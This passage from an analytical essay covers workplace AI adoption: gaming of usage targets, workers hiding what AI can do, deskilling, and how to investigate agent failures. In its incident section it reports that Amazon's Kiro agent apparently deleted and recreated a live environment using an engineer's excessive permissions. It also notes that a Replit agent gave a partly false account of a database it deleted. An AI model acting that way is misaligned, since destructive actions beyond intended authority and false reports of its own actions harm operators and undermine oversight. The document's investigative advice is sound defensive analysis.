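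Meta denies this. A human resources director declared that business leaders had made the selections using criteria such as job level, past ratings, tenure and skills, and that AI had made none of them. In July the judge refused to halt the dismissals while the claims went to arbitration. The judge saw "serious questions going to the merits" but did not find that the employees were likely to win (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The two sides' statements conflicted, and nobody had yet tested Meta's account against its internal documents. The ruling did not settle whether token counts played any part. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that the court might still grant a longer-lasting order after seeing more evidence.

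Whoever is right about Meta, other companies can avoid a flaw in usage totals. An employee on leave for two months out of six will use about a third fewer tokens than an otherwise identical colleague. Dividing by days worked corrects for the absence, but not for the practice the employee missed. Keeping usage figures out of dismissal decisions is simpler.

Employees also have to believe that the company keeps usage out of performance reviews. Amazon apparently told its staff that token use wouldn't affect their reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they worried managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

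Amazon closed its own leaderboard, Kirorank, in May 2026, saying it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected it was closed because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, including one who said they did so after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. These interviews show that gaming happened at Amazon, but not how common it was. The best evidence of how common gaming is remains the 31% at the medical-device company.

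Amazon changed its guidance for software engineers that October. Terkowitz acknowledged that the company had sometimes measured token use, adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes, and called such measures "deeply flawed". Using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. Under the memo, engineers should judge themselves by long-term results. If current AI tools don't benefit their work, which the memo describes as "a finding, not a failing", they should document why and tell their manager.

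Amazon still tracks usage, however, and the memo also argues that usage correlates well with the results that matter. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the memo encourages managers to look at the people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use in their teams, and to find out why the first group uses AI so little and whether the second group's output has risen to match. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that an engineer who honestly reports that AI doesn't help is in an awkward position. Their usage will be low, so they may end up in the group that managers are watching.

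The correlation is weaker support for usage figures than it may seem. Teams that use a lot of AI may produce more because AI helps them, but good teams may also adopt new tools sooner, and some kinds of work suit AI better than others. The correlation can also disappear once people have a reason to raise their usage figures. At the medical-device company, an employee's total number of queries had no clear relationship with their sales. Sales were higher in months when an employee made more work-related queries and lower in months with more filler queries, so the total concealed both patterns.

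### Work that heavy users pass to colleagues

Heavy AI use can burden colleagues. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation. In September 2026 he complained that some of them were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues must spend time reviewing. *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture* (Huynh, 2026) describes a senior product manager at Amazon who presented a six-page document at a meeting and was obviously reading it for the first time. Huynh, a former Amazon employee, heard the story from someone at the meeting. Readers used to be able to take a long Amazon memo as evidence that its writer had thought about the subject, but an AI can now produce six pages without anyone doing so.

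The best-known attempt to measure this cost is a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, published in Harvard Business Review as *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Of 1,150 American desk workers, about 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. About half the recipients thought the sender was less creative, capable and reliable than before.

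These figures are based on memory and guesswork. Recipients often couldn't know whether an AI had written a document, and they may have been quicker to suspect one if the document was bad. People sent each other poor reports before 2023 too, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. It also leaves out the time that senders saved and the AI-assisted documents that nobody noticed because they were fine. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in such problems. The survey is good evidence that many office workers feel burdened by colleagues' AI output, but it can't show that AI has reduced productivity overall, and it didn't test whether usage targets make the problem worse.

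Agent use can rise while a team loses time. Suppose a clerk in the invoice team has an agent write a report on late deliveries and sends it out without reading it, which saves the clerk 90 minutes. Six colleagues then spend an extra 20 minutes each working out which parts are wrong. The team has lost half an hour, but the clerk has saved time and has a higher usage figure. A usage target gives the clerk another reason to send the report, and the two hours its readers spent don't appear in any statistic.

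One remedy is to hold senders responsible for AI-generated work as if they had written it, and to let recipients return anything the sender clearly hasn't read. This takes almost no money or effort, but junior staff may not dare to return a document to someone senior. In Huynh's story, nobody at the meeting spoke up because the presenter was the most senior person there.

### Alternatives and how people can game them

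A company that wants people to use AI well has several alternatives to a permanent target:

| Approach | Main advantage | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary target | The pressure to produce filler ends | Submit filler and wait for the end date |
| Paid training time | It reduces the cost of learning | Attend the session and answer email |
| Team outcomes | It rewards value rather than use | Rely on others' effort, or push costs onto another team |
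| AI budget | It makes people weigh up the cost | Spend what is left before the period ends |
| Quality-adjusted output | Filler earns nothing | Choose easy tasks, or have friends approve the work |

The medical-device company's figures suggest that a temporary target could last a very short time. Of the employees who first used the assistant between April and June, about 70% did so in April. Two more months of pressure brought in far fewer people, while existing users kept producing filler. However, if a company announces when the target will end, sceptics can wait until then.

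Training takes less extra time than it appears to, because a quota also uses working time. At a minute each, 200 queries a month take over three hours. The company could instead use those hours for training, letting employees try the assistant on their own work with an experienced colleague nearby. None of the studies here compared the two, but training at least addresses the reason people hesitate.

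Rewarding a team for its results removes the incentive to produce filler. For the invoice team, the measure might be the total cost of checks, errors and late fees per 1,000 invoices. But sharing the reward weakens each person's incentive. If six people divide a tenth of any saving equally, an employee whose idea saves $600 gets $10. The result also depends on luck, since one missed $20,000 error would cancel the savings from months of careful work. And the team could improve its figures by holding every doubtful invoice, leaving suppliers to bear the cost of the delay.

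More companies set AI budgets in 2026 as the bills arrived. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use. Osmonbekov cites an extreme case from Axios, in which an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no limits. A cap prevents such waste and makes people ask whether a task is worth the tokens, but it doesn't get people who have never tried the tool to start. People may also give a difficult job to a cheap model that isn't good enough, or paste company documents into a personal account once their allowance runs out. If managers treat an unspent budget as a sign of reluctance to use AI, the cap becomes another usage target.

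Employees could game a target for quality-adjusted output. To measure that output, the company could use a classifier like the one in the study by Gong and colleagues and count only work-related queries that aren't repeats. But the researchers ran their classifier in May 2026, months after employees had written the queries, so nobody had tried to fool it. If it had affected their pay, employees would soon have learned that naming a product gets a query counted as work.

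A better target for agent use would count the tasks whose results someone else accepted and didn't have to redo within a month. Employees would then favour easy tasks and friendly reviewers, so a manager would need to check a random sample of those tasks. That takes time, and if the team's tasks vary a lot, the manager might learn as much by asking people what they use the agent for.

### The case for a crude target at the start

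Despite all this, a crude target can be worthwhile for a few weeks. Before anyone has used a tool, the company can't measure the quality of the work done with it. Neither the company nor its employees know which tasks the tool suits, and the quickest way to find out is for employees to try it. Because colleagues can copy whatever works, each person has less reason to experiment than the company would like. A simple count of use is easy to explain and can start immediately.

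Some filler may then be a reasonable trade for getting people started. The figures for the medical-device company suggest roughly 25 filler queries per employee per month under the first target. At one minute each, 5,000 employees would waste about 2,100 hours a month, or 6,250 hours between April and June. Over the same period, about 2,200 people used the assistant for the first time. If each of them then saved an hour a month, the company would recover the lost time in under three months. If only a quarter of them kept using it, recovery would take about 11 months. The minute and the hour are assumptions, and the calculation is generous to the target because it credits it with every new user. Gong and colleagues warn that a target can be too low to get people past the first difficulties, and their results don't show which level is best.

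The argument is weaker for agents, because tasks run only to meet a target cost more and can do damage. It also applies only until people have tried the tool, because after that the gain from new users shrinks every month while the waste continues.

A target for invoices would be pointless for the invoice team, since the agent already handles all of them. But the six reviewers might not have tried it for other work, such as summarising disputes with suppliers or preparing the month-end report. The head of accounts payable could ask each of them to give the agent three real tasks a week for six weeks and to write a line about whether they used the result. Tasks where the agent was no help would count as much as successes, and weeks on leave would be excluded. The agent's permissions would stay the same, so nobody could meet the target by letting it do something that needs approval.

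This would produce 108 short notes. A few would be made up, so the head could pick ten at random and ask to see the work. If most of the notes on supplier disputes were favourable and most of those on the month-end report weren't, the team would know where to use the agent, and the target could end on schedule.

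## Preserving motivation and skill among the people who work with agents

If the head of accounts payable asks the reviewers what the agent is good for, their answers will depend partly on what they think will happen as a result. A reviewer who has found a way to save ten hours a week could explain it to everyone, or could write that the agent was "some help with disputes" and keep the saved time for themselves.

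### When it pays to keep quiet

People may hold back at work if their employer uses good results to judge how much more it can ask for. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet planners based each factory's target partly on its output the year before. A manager who beat the target by a wide margin could expect a much harder one next time, so many managers held output back.

Suppose one of the invoice team's six reviewers works out how to have the agent assemble the documents for supplier disputes and the month-end report. This saves ten of the 20 hours a week the reviewer spends on work other than checking. If the other five copied the method, the team would save 60 hours a week, worth $3,000, or $150,000 over a 50-week year.

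Suppose also that the reviewer values a quiet hour at work at $15, which makes silence worth $7,500 a year, and that losing the job would cost them $30,000. Sixty hours is one and a half full-time jobs. If the company responds by cutting one of the six posts at random, the reviewer's expected loss is $5,000. Compared with saying nothing, disclosure then has these effects in the first year:

| What the company does | Quiet hours lost | Risk to the job | Payment | Total |
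|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises quotas and cuts a post | −$7,500 | −$5,000 | – | −$12,500 |
| Does the same, but pays the reviewer 10% of the team's saving | −$7,500 | −$5,000 | +$15,000 | +$2,500 |
| Guarantees everyone other work at the same pay | −$7,500 | – | – | −$7,500 |
| Gives the guarantee and pays the 10% | −$7,500 | – | +$15,000 | +$7,500 |

Under the first policy, a sensible reviewer says nothing, and the company never learns of a method worth $150,000. The guarantee removes the fear, but a reviewer who speaks up still gives up ten quiet hours a week for nothing. The payment works only because it is based on the colleagues' savings as well as the reviewer's own. Ten per cent of the reviewer's own saving would be $50 a week, a third of the value of staying silent.

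Under the second policy, the other five reviewers run the same risk of losing their jobs but receive nothing, so they have good reason to ask the discoverer not to tell the managers about the method.

### What people hide

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI system. When the effort behind a piece of work came up, 82% of the accounts described letting AI obscure it, and under 6% described resisting this. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. People took much more care to ensure they could stand behind the content, for example by checking references before they signed. But the 82% includes people who never mentioned the subject, and a language model did most of the sorting. The study shows that silence about effort is common, but not that fear of a higher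 quota causes it.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, comes closer to the ratchet effect. It found that the time people saved with AI turned into leisure at work rather than higher measured output. *AI's hidden catch* (Wright, 2026) reports the opposite, citing Berkeley research in which people with AI worked faster, took on more tasks and extended their days, often without being asked. Both may be right about different workplaces, because people have a reason to show what they can do if they expect a promotion, but not if they expect a bigger quota.

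People give mixed answers when asked directly whether they disclose their AI use. In *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, a survey by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, nearly 80% of American office workers said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. Among the freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 39% would mention it only if a client asked, often because they thought AI was too common to be worth mentioning, and 7% wouldn't disclose it at all. People also seem to understate their own use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of others' use. Employees who are open about using an agent may still not say how much time it saves them.

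The best evidence that people withhold what they know for strategic reasons comes from an experiment in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025). American workers watched a video about what AI can do at work, and half saw a version explaining that companies can train such systems on records of their employees' work. In the September 2025 draft, with 1,039 participants, those who saw this version were about 6% less willing to give their employer useful information from their private messages or from their AI prompt histories, where the invoice reviewer's method would be.

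Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* also reports a later version that offered participants $10 in real money for the use of their past survey answers in AI training. Of those who saw the explanation, 41% turned the money down, compared with 25% of the others. Survey answers are less valuable than years of experience with difficult suppliers, but those who refused gave up money to keep them out of AI training.

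News of layoffs probably adds to the reluctance. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), American employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, and other research has found that layoffs make the remaining staff less willing to adopt AI. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but their employees can't easily tell whether they did.

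### The cost of being seen to use AI

An employee may also hide AI use because of what other people will think. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, seeing an AI's recommendation after each choice and having the option to switch to it. They earned $10 and could win a second job at double the pay, depending partly on a score from a human resources specialist.

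Almog told one group that the specialist would see only how many answers they got right. He told a second group that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Both groups knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so using it well should have counted in their favour. The second group still switched less often than the first (in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). Almog tried to reassure a third group by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong records on the platform, but this made no difference.

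A short model explains the loss. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right, which was 85% here. Someone who cares only about accuracy switches whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator treats each switch as costing a fraction *λ* of a correct answer, the worker switches only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*.

With a penalty of 0.1, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI is more likely to be right.

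The real penalty may be larger. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, with a bonus that depended on their partner's accuracy. They marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer, so *λ* is about a third. A worker who expected this penalty would stick with any answer they were more than about 52% sure of. People most feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement.

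This was a half-hour job for a stranger, and the AI gave advice rather than acting. But other experiments have found a similar stigma. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports 1,215 raters. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers rated the same piece of code. Those who believed its writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

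In an Atlassian experiment, 961 people rated a colleague based on one email. When the email mentioned AI, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. The tendency to see AI users as lazy almost disappeared among people who said their teams celebrated AI use. Atlassian concludes that culture is the remedy, but it didn't assign people to teams, so those teams may attract people who already like AI.

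The invoice team's log records how often each reviewer changes the agent's figures. If annual appraisals include that rate, a reviewer who accepts 97% of the figures because 97% are right may worry about looking idle and start changing correct ones. The steward needs the log to trace mistakes, but the share of deliberately planted errors that a reviewer catches is a better measure for appraisals.

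### Promises that make disclosure worthwhile

A company that wants to share gains with employees has to commit to doing so before they reveal their methods, because once it knows a method it has little reason to pay for it. Employees may also be losing bargaining power. Quartz (2026) quotes Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School on junior lawyers who now bill more but keep a smaller share, because "if you demand anything more, there's AI".

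*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes OutcomeShare, which ties rewards to independently verified results per unit of cost. In the paper's theory and simulations, employees, employers and AI suppliers all gain. The paper doesn't test the scheme on real employees, who might doubt that the company will keep its word.

Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, is the classic example of an employer that tried to settle that doubt. It has long paid production workers by the piece, with a policy of not cutting a rate just because someone earns a lot under it. Since 1958 it has also guaranteed long-serving employees a minimum number of hours, though not a particular job. The company has prospered, but it also pays large bonuses and hires carefully, so we can't tell from its record what either promise achieves alone.

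More recently, Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, said in 2023 that it had retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior-design advisers since 2021, while a chatbot took over nearly half of the enquiries to its call centres. This shows that large-scale redeployment is possible, but not whether it made staff more willing to reveal what AI could do. A guarantee also has a cost for the company, which gets 60 free hours a week from the invoice team rather than $3,000 in cash. Those hours are valuable only if there is other useful work.

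Giving credit costs less. The company can record who devised each automation and count colleagues' use of it in that person's appraisal. Staff ideas led to BNY's digital employees, which suggests that people will speak up where managers welcome it, but this example doesn't isolate the effect of credit. Credit may also weaken the stigma, because it treats skill with an agent as an achievement. The count should cover only uses that saved a colleague time, or people will ask their friends to run the automation just to raise the count.

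Consultation matters because employees can undercut one another. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers might own the records of their work and sell them to the employer, an idea most of their participants liked. But if two reviewers' records would train an agent equally well, the company needs only one set and can play the reviewers off against each other until the price is close to nothing. If the reviewers bargain together, the company gets both sets or neither, so they can ask for a share of what the agent is worth. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers.

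Employee-elected works councils in Germany already have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff, which would often include an agent's log. None of the studies here measured whether this right makes employees more forthcoming.

### Who pays for a skill that is rarely used

A reviewer who shares everything and keeps the job may still get worse at it. The head of accounts payable can judge the agent's work because they spent years processing invoices by hand. A successor who has only watched an agent process them may not be able to judge it, and a junior clerk may never get the chance to learn.

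*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats preserving employees' skill as an investment problem. In the paper's model, an AI does better work than the employee when it functions, but it sometimes fails, and the employee then has to do the job alone. While the AI is working, the company chooses how much to involve the employee. Involvement lowers output today but maintains the skill the company needs when the AI fails.

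The employee's skill holds steady only if the company involves them in at least this share of the work:

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is how fast unused skill fades and *φ* is how fast people learn. With two of the paper's illustrative values, *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 95% if it fails 3% of the time. A more reliable AI thus makes the skill less useful and harder to maintain. The formula assumes that people learn mainly by dealing with failures, so deliberate practice might cost less.

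Workers can also take the skill to another employer. If a clerk has learned to spot wrong freight bills, a competitor can hire her at the market wage without having paid for her training. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers would therefore pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learned. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one of two identical firms ends up involving its employees fully and the other not at all. The second firm earns about 4% more per worker because it can hire people the first has trained.

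Competition for staff can also encourage firms to maintain their employees' skills, since people may prefer an employer who does. But in the model this mostly benefits employees who are already nearly as good as the AI. A firm whose staff can't leave invests most in the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. Job mobility can therefore help experienced clerks while leaving juniors with less training.

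A company may underinvest in its staff's skill even if nobody ever leaves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares organisations that use better and worse automatic checkers alongside people. In its numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker first fails, detection drops to 21.5%. In the organisation with the worst checker, detection drops from 86.8% to 75.0%. The first organisation expects the loss of skill and accepts it because extra skill prevents few errors while such a good checker is working.

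Clients could pay part of the cost of keeping staff able to catch AI errors. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers professional firms that promise compensation if an AI's error gets past them. The promise costs less for a firm whose staff can still catch errors, so clients can treat it as some evidence of that skill. In the model, insurance makes the promise better evidence only if the insurer inspects how the firm keeps its people in practice. An internal invoice team has no such clients, so its employer has to decide what the skill is worth.

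### How much skill people lose

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical AI, describes a Polish study of 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. They found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in who came to the clinics could explain some of the fall.

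A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
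| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, since some did very few in the last period. AI had neither taught these doctors anything lasting nor made them worse. With so few doctors, though, the results don't rule out a fall to about 23% in the experienced group. AI hadn't helped that group, so they may never have relied on it.

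The evidence on learners is stronger because some of it comes from randomised experiments. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several. Programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse once they had to work alone. A version that guided them largely avoided this harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar contrast in practice records covering several years. People who used AI to complement their own practice did better in contests that prohibited AI than people who let it replace practice. However, they chose for themselves how to use AI, and the more committed ones may have been more likely to keep practising.

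The evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill is stronger than the evidence that it takes away one they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the field evidence for skill loss as thin and contested, and cites aviation as the best-established precedent. Pilots who rely on automation can still handle the controls but get worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. If invoice processing is similar, a clerk who relies on an agent will remember how to enter a payment long after losing the habit of noticing when something is wrong with it.

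*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied the introduction of a camera system that could overturn line calls in professional tennis. Officials' overall accuracy on close balls didn't get worse, perhaps because they still made every first call without seeing the system's answer.

### Keeping people in practice

Some industries require regular practice by law. Gan and Gan describe how an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. This supports requiring recent practice,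 but it doesn't show how much is enough.

Having all six reviewers on the invoice team process invoices without the agent for two hours a week would cost $600 a week. At the 3% error rate with full review, each percentage point increase in the share of errors they catch is worth $120 a week. The practice pays for itself if it keeps that share five points higher than it would be without the practice. It may also help morale, since Penn State reports a study in which passive use of AI made work feel less meaningful.

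The team can measure how well reviewers work without the agent by giving them some old invoices with the agent's figures hidden and comparing the results each quarter. Planted errors in the normal queue don't test this, because reviewers can see the agent's answer. If unaided results fall, the team should increase unaided practice before the agent breaks down, because training that starts then comes too late for that week's invoices.

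Juniors need more than two hours a week. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group report that Singh and colleagues cite. Singh and colleagues also mention rules that make people handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. Companies use both practices, but their paper gives no measurements of the effects.

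The invoice team could protect one training post and have each new clerk process 500 invoices by hand first. At 12 minutes each, that takes 100 hours and costs up to $5,000. If the clerk then leaves for a competitor, the company has paid to train the competitor's reviewer. A levy on all employers can spread that cost. Britain has charged large employers a levy to fund apprenticeships since 2017. Without a levy, a company that wants someone ready to replace its head of accounts payable in ten years has to accept that some of the people it trains will leave.

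## Assigning responsibility after a failure, inside the firm and in law

Even when a company trains its people well, its agents will sometimes do damage, and somebody has to work out why. Amazon has had to do this at least twice, once for a cloud service and once for its shop. Both times the press and the company gave different explanations, and the differences show what an investigation needs to find out.

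### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the newspaper's report.

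In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

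These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineer didn't need approval from a second person, which Amazon would normally require. If so, an engineer had too much access and the agent inherited it. Amazon didn't say in its public reply whether Kiro had deleted anything.

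The newspaper also described a second outage, involving a different Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore agreed that it happened but disagreed about which part of the company it affected. Neither source is ideal, since the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon sells the agent in question.

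### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The site reportedly lost 120,000 orders on 2 March and another 6.3 million on 5 March, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

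Fortune reports that the Financial Times and CNBC both saw internal documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting where managers were to discuss the outages. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, also acknowledged that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI.

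Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't identify which outage this was, so people outside the company can't tell how many of the lost orders, if any, were related to AI.

| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon |
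|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Someone had set up an engineer's access wrongly |
| Role of AI in the March outages | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a pattern going back months | One incident involved an AI tool, and its cause was unrelated to AI |
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers now need it | They don't |

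The disagreement about whether Amazon requires extra senior approval is the hardest to resolve. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Treadwell reportedly announced the requirement, but also reports Amazon's denial that the requirement exists. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless treats the extra senior reviews as fact and bases its advice on them.

Amazon's separate 90-day "code safety reset" may explain part of the confusion. According to NDTV, Business Insider reported that the reset covers about 335 critical retail systems and requires engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them. As described, it applies to all changes to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore require more review of many AI-assisted changes and still truthfully deny having a rule about AI. That would reconcile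 most of the reports, but it doesn't explain the email.

### What "user error" and "the AI did it" leave out

Amazon defended "user error" by arguing that the December outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. An investigator can examine this claim by imagining one change at a time. If the engineer had had the right permissions, Kiro couldn't have caused the outage, so the permissions were a cause. An experienced engineer working by hand with the same excessive permissions might also have deleted a live environment, but that seems less likely. If they wouldn't have, the agent's choice was a cause too, and a report that includes only one of the two causes is incomplete.

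Amazon's claim that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence deserves more sympathy than it got. Amazon was urging its engineers to use Kiro every week. If engineers use AI tools in 80% of their changes, those tools will be involved in about 80% of outages even if they add no risk. To tell whether they add risk, we would need to compare outages per thousand changes with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates in its statements, and two outages are too few to settle the question.

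Calling a failure "user error" can hide the decisions that made the error possible. Somebody at Amazon decided that an agent should inherit an engineer's access, and somebody allowed changes to a live system without a second approval. Amazon seems to have understood this, because it responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also wrote that in the March incident that involved AI, "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon still blamed a user, but it acknowledged that the design of its systems made the impact worse.

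Blaming the AI can also hide the decisions that contributed to a failure. A company that blames Kiro for the deletion will want a better agent, and may give the new one the same access. In the wiki incident, the agent gave bad advice, but somebody had left the outdated page where the agent could find it. If nobody is responsible for keeping a page current, replacing the agent won't prevent the next mistake.

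### How to investigate a failure

An investigation can avoid both phrases by asking what happened before it asks who was at fault. The Amazon incidents suggest five questions:

| Question | What it would mean for the Kiro outage | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Which commands Kiro ran, and what the engineer had asked for | A timed log under the agent's own identity, the instructions, the model version, and copies of the documents it read |
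| Who set its authority? | Who gave the engineer such broad access, and who let Kiro inherit it | A history of permission changes, with names and reasons |
| Who could have stopped it? | Whether anyone could have interrupted the deletion in time | Alerts, approval requests, attempts to stop the agent, and the duty rota |
| What could the reviewer see? | Whether Kiro displayed the deletion before carrying it out | The approval screen as it looked at the time |
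| What targets and deadlines applied? | Whether the engineer was short of time or trying to meet a usage goal | Targets, workloads and messages about deadlines |

The company should save these records before anyone starts repairs. Once a colleague corrects the wiki page, investigators can no longer tell what the agent read. They should also keep early drafts of the incident report. Whoever removed the reference to AI at Amazon may have been correcting a mistake, but a version history with a reason for each change would make that easy to check.

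Investigators can ask an agent to explain a failure, but they should compare every step of its account with what other systems logged, because the account may be false. The Replit agent, for example, gave a partly false account of the database it had deleted.

Someone outside the chain of decisions should lead the investigation. In the invoice team, the finance director appointed the head of accounts payable as steward, so both have an interest in the outcome. An internal auditor would be a better choice or, in a small company, a manager from another department.

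Suppose IT installs a new version of the invoice agent's model on a Monday. The agent starts paying for the goods ordered instead of the goods delivered, and its error rate jumps from 0.5% to 20%. The team checks its weekly sample of 50 invoices late on Friday. By then the agent has paid 1,000 invoices, and the 200 it paid wrongly have cost the firm $80,000.

The log shows that the agent opened the receipts but used the wrong figure. The technical owner never told the steward about the new version, although the team's rules required it. If the steward had known, the agent would have gone back to asking before it paid, and the reviewers would probably have noticed the problem within hours. The steward could have stopped the agent at any time that week but had no reason to, because nobody looked at the sample until Friday.

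The timing of the sample greatly affected the loss. If reviewers had checked ten invoices each evening instead of 50 on Friday, they would still have spent five hours a week. Each invoice would have had a 16% chance of containing an error that they caught, so their chance of catching at least one on a given evening would have been 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%. The agent would have run for an average of 1.2 days before somebody noticed, and the loss would have been about $19,000. The Friday schedule therefore accounts for roughly $60,000 of the damage, but nobody would think to examine it if they put the failure down to "user error" or "the AI did it".

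Investigators should judge the Friday schedule by what people knew when they chose it. Doing all the checks at once is more convenient, and a daily sample would have turned up an error on about one day in 25 even while the agent was working normally. The schedule may have been a reasonable choice that went badly, and the company can change it without blaming the person who chose it.

### How punishment can discourage reporting

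An investigation depends on people admitting what they did, and the company's disciplinary rules affect whether they will. Suppose a reviewer realises that they approved a bad invoice. If they report it, they get a formal warning, which they would pay $1,000 to avoid. If they keep quiet, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out. In that case they would get the warning and lose a further $2,000 for concealing the mistake. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $3,000 = $600, which is less than the $1,000 cost of reporting, so a self-interested reviewer says nothing.

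Let *P* be the penalty for an honest mistake, *C* the extra penalty for hiding it, and *d* the chance of discovery. Reporting is the better choice for the reviewer only if

*P* < *d* × *C* / (1 − *d*).

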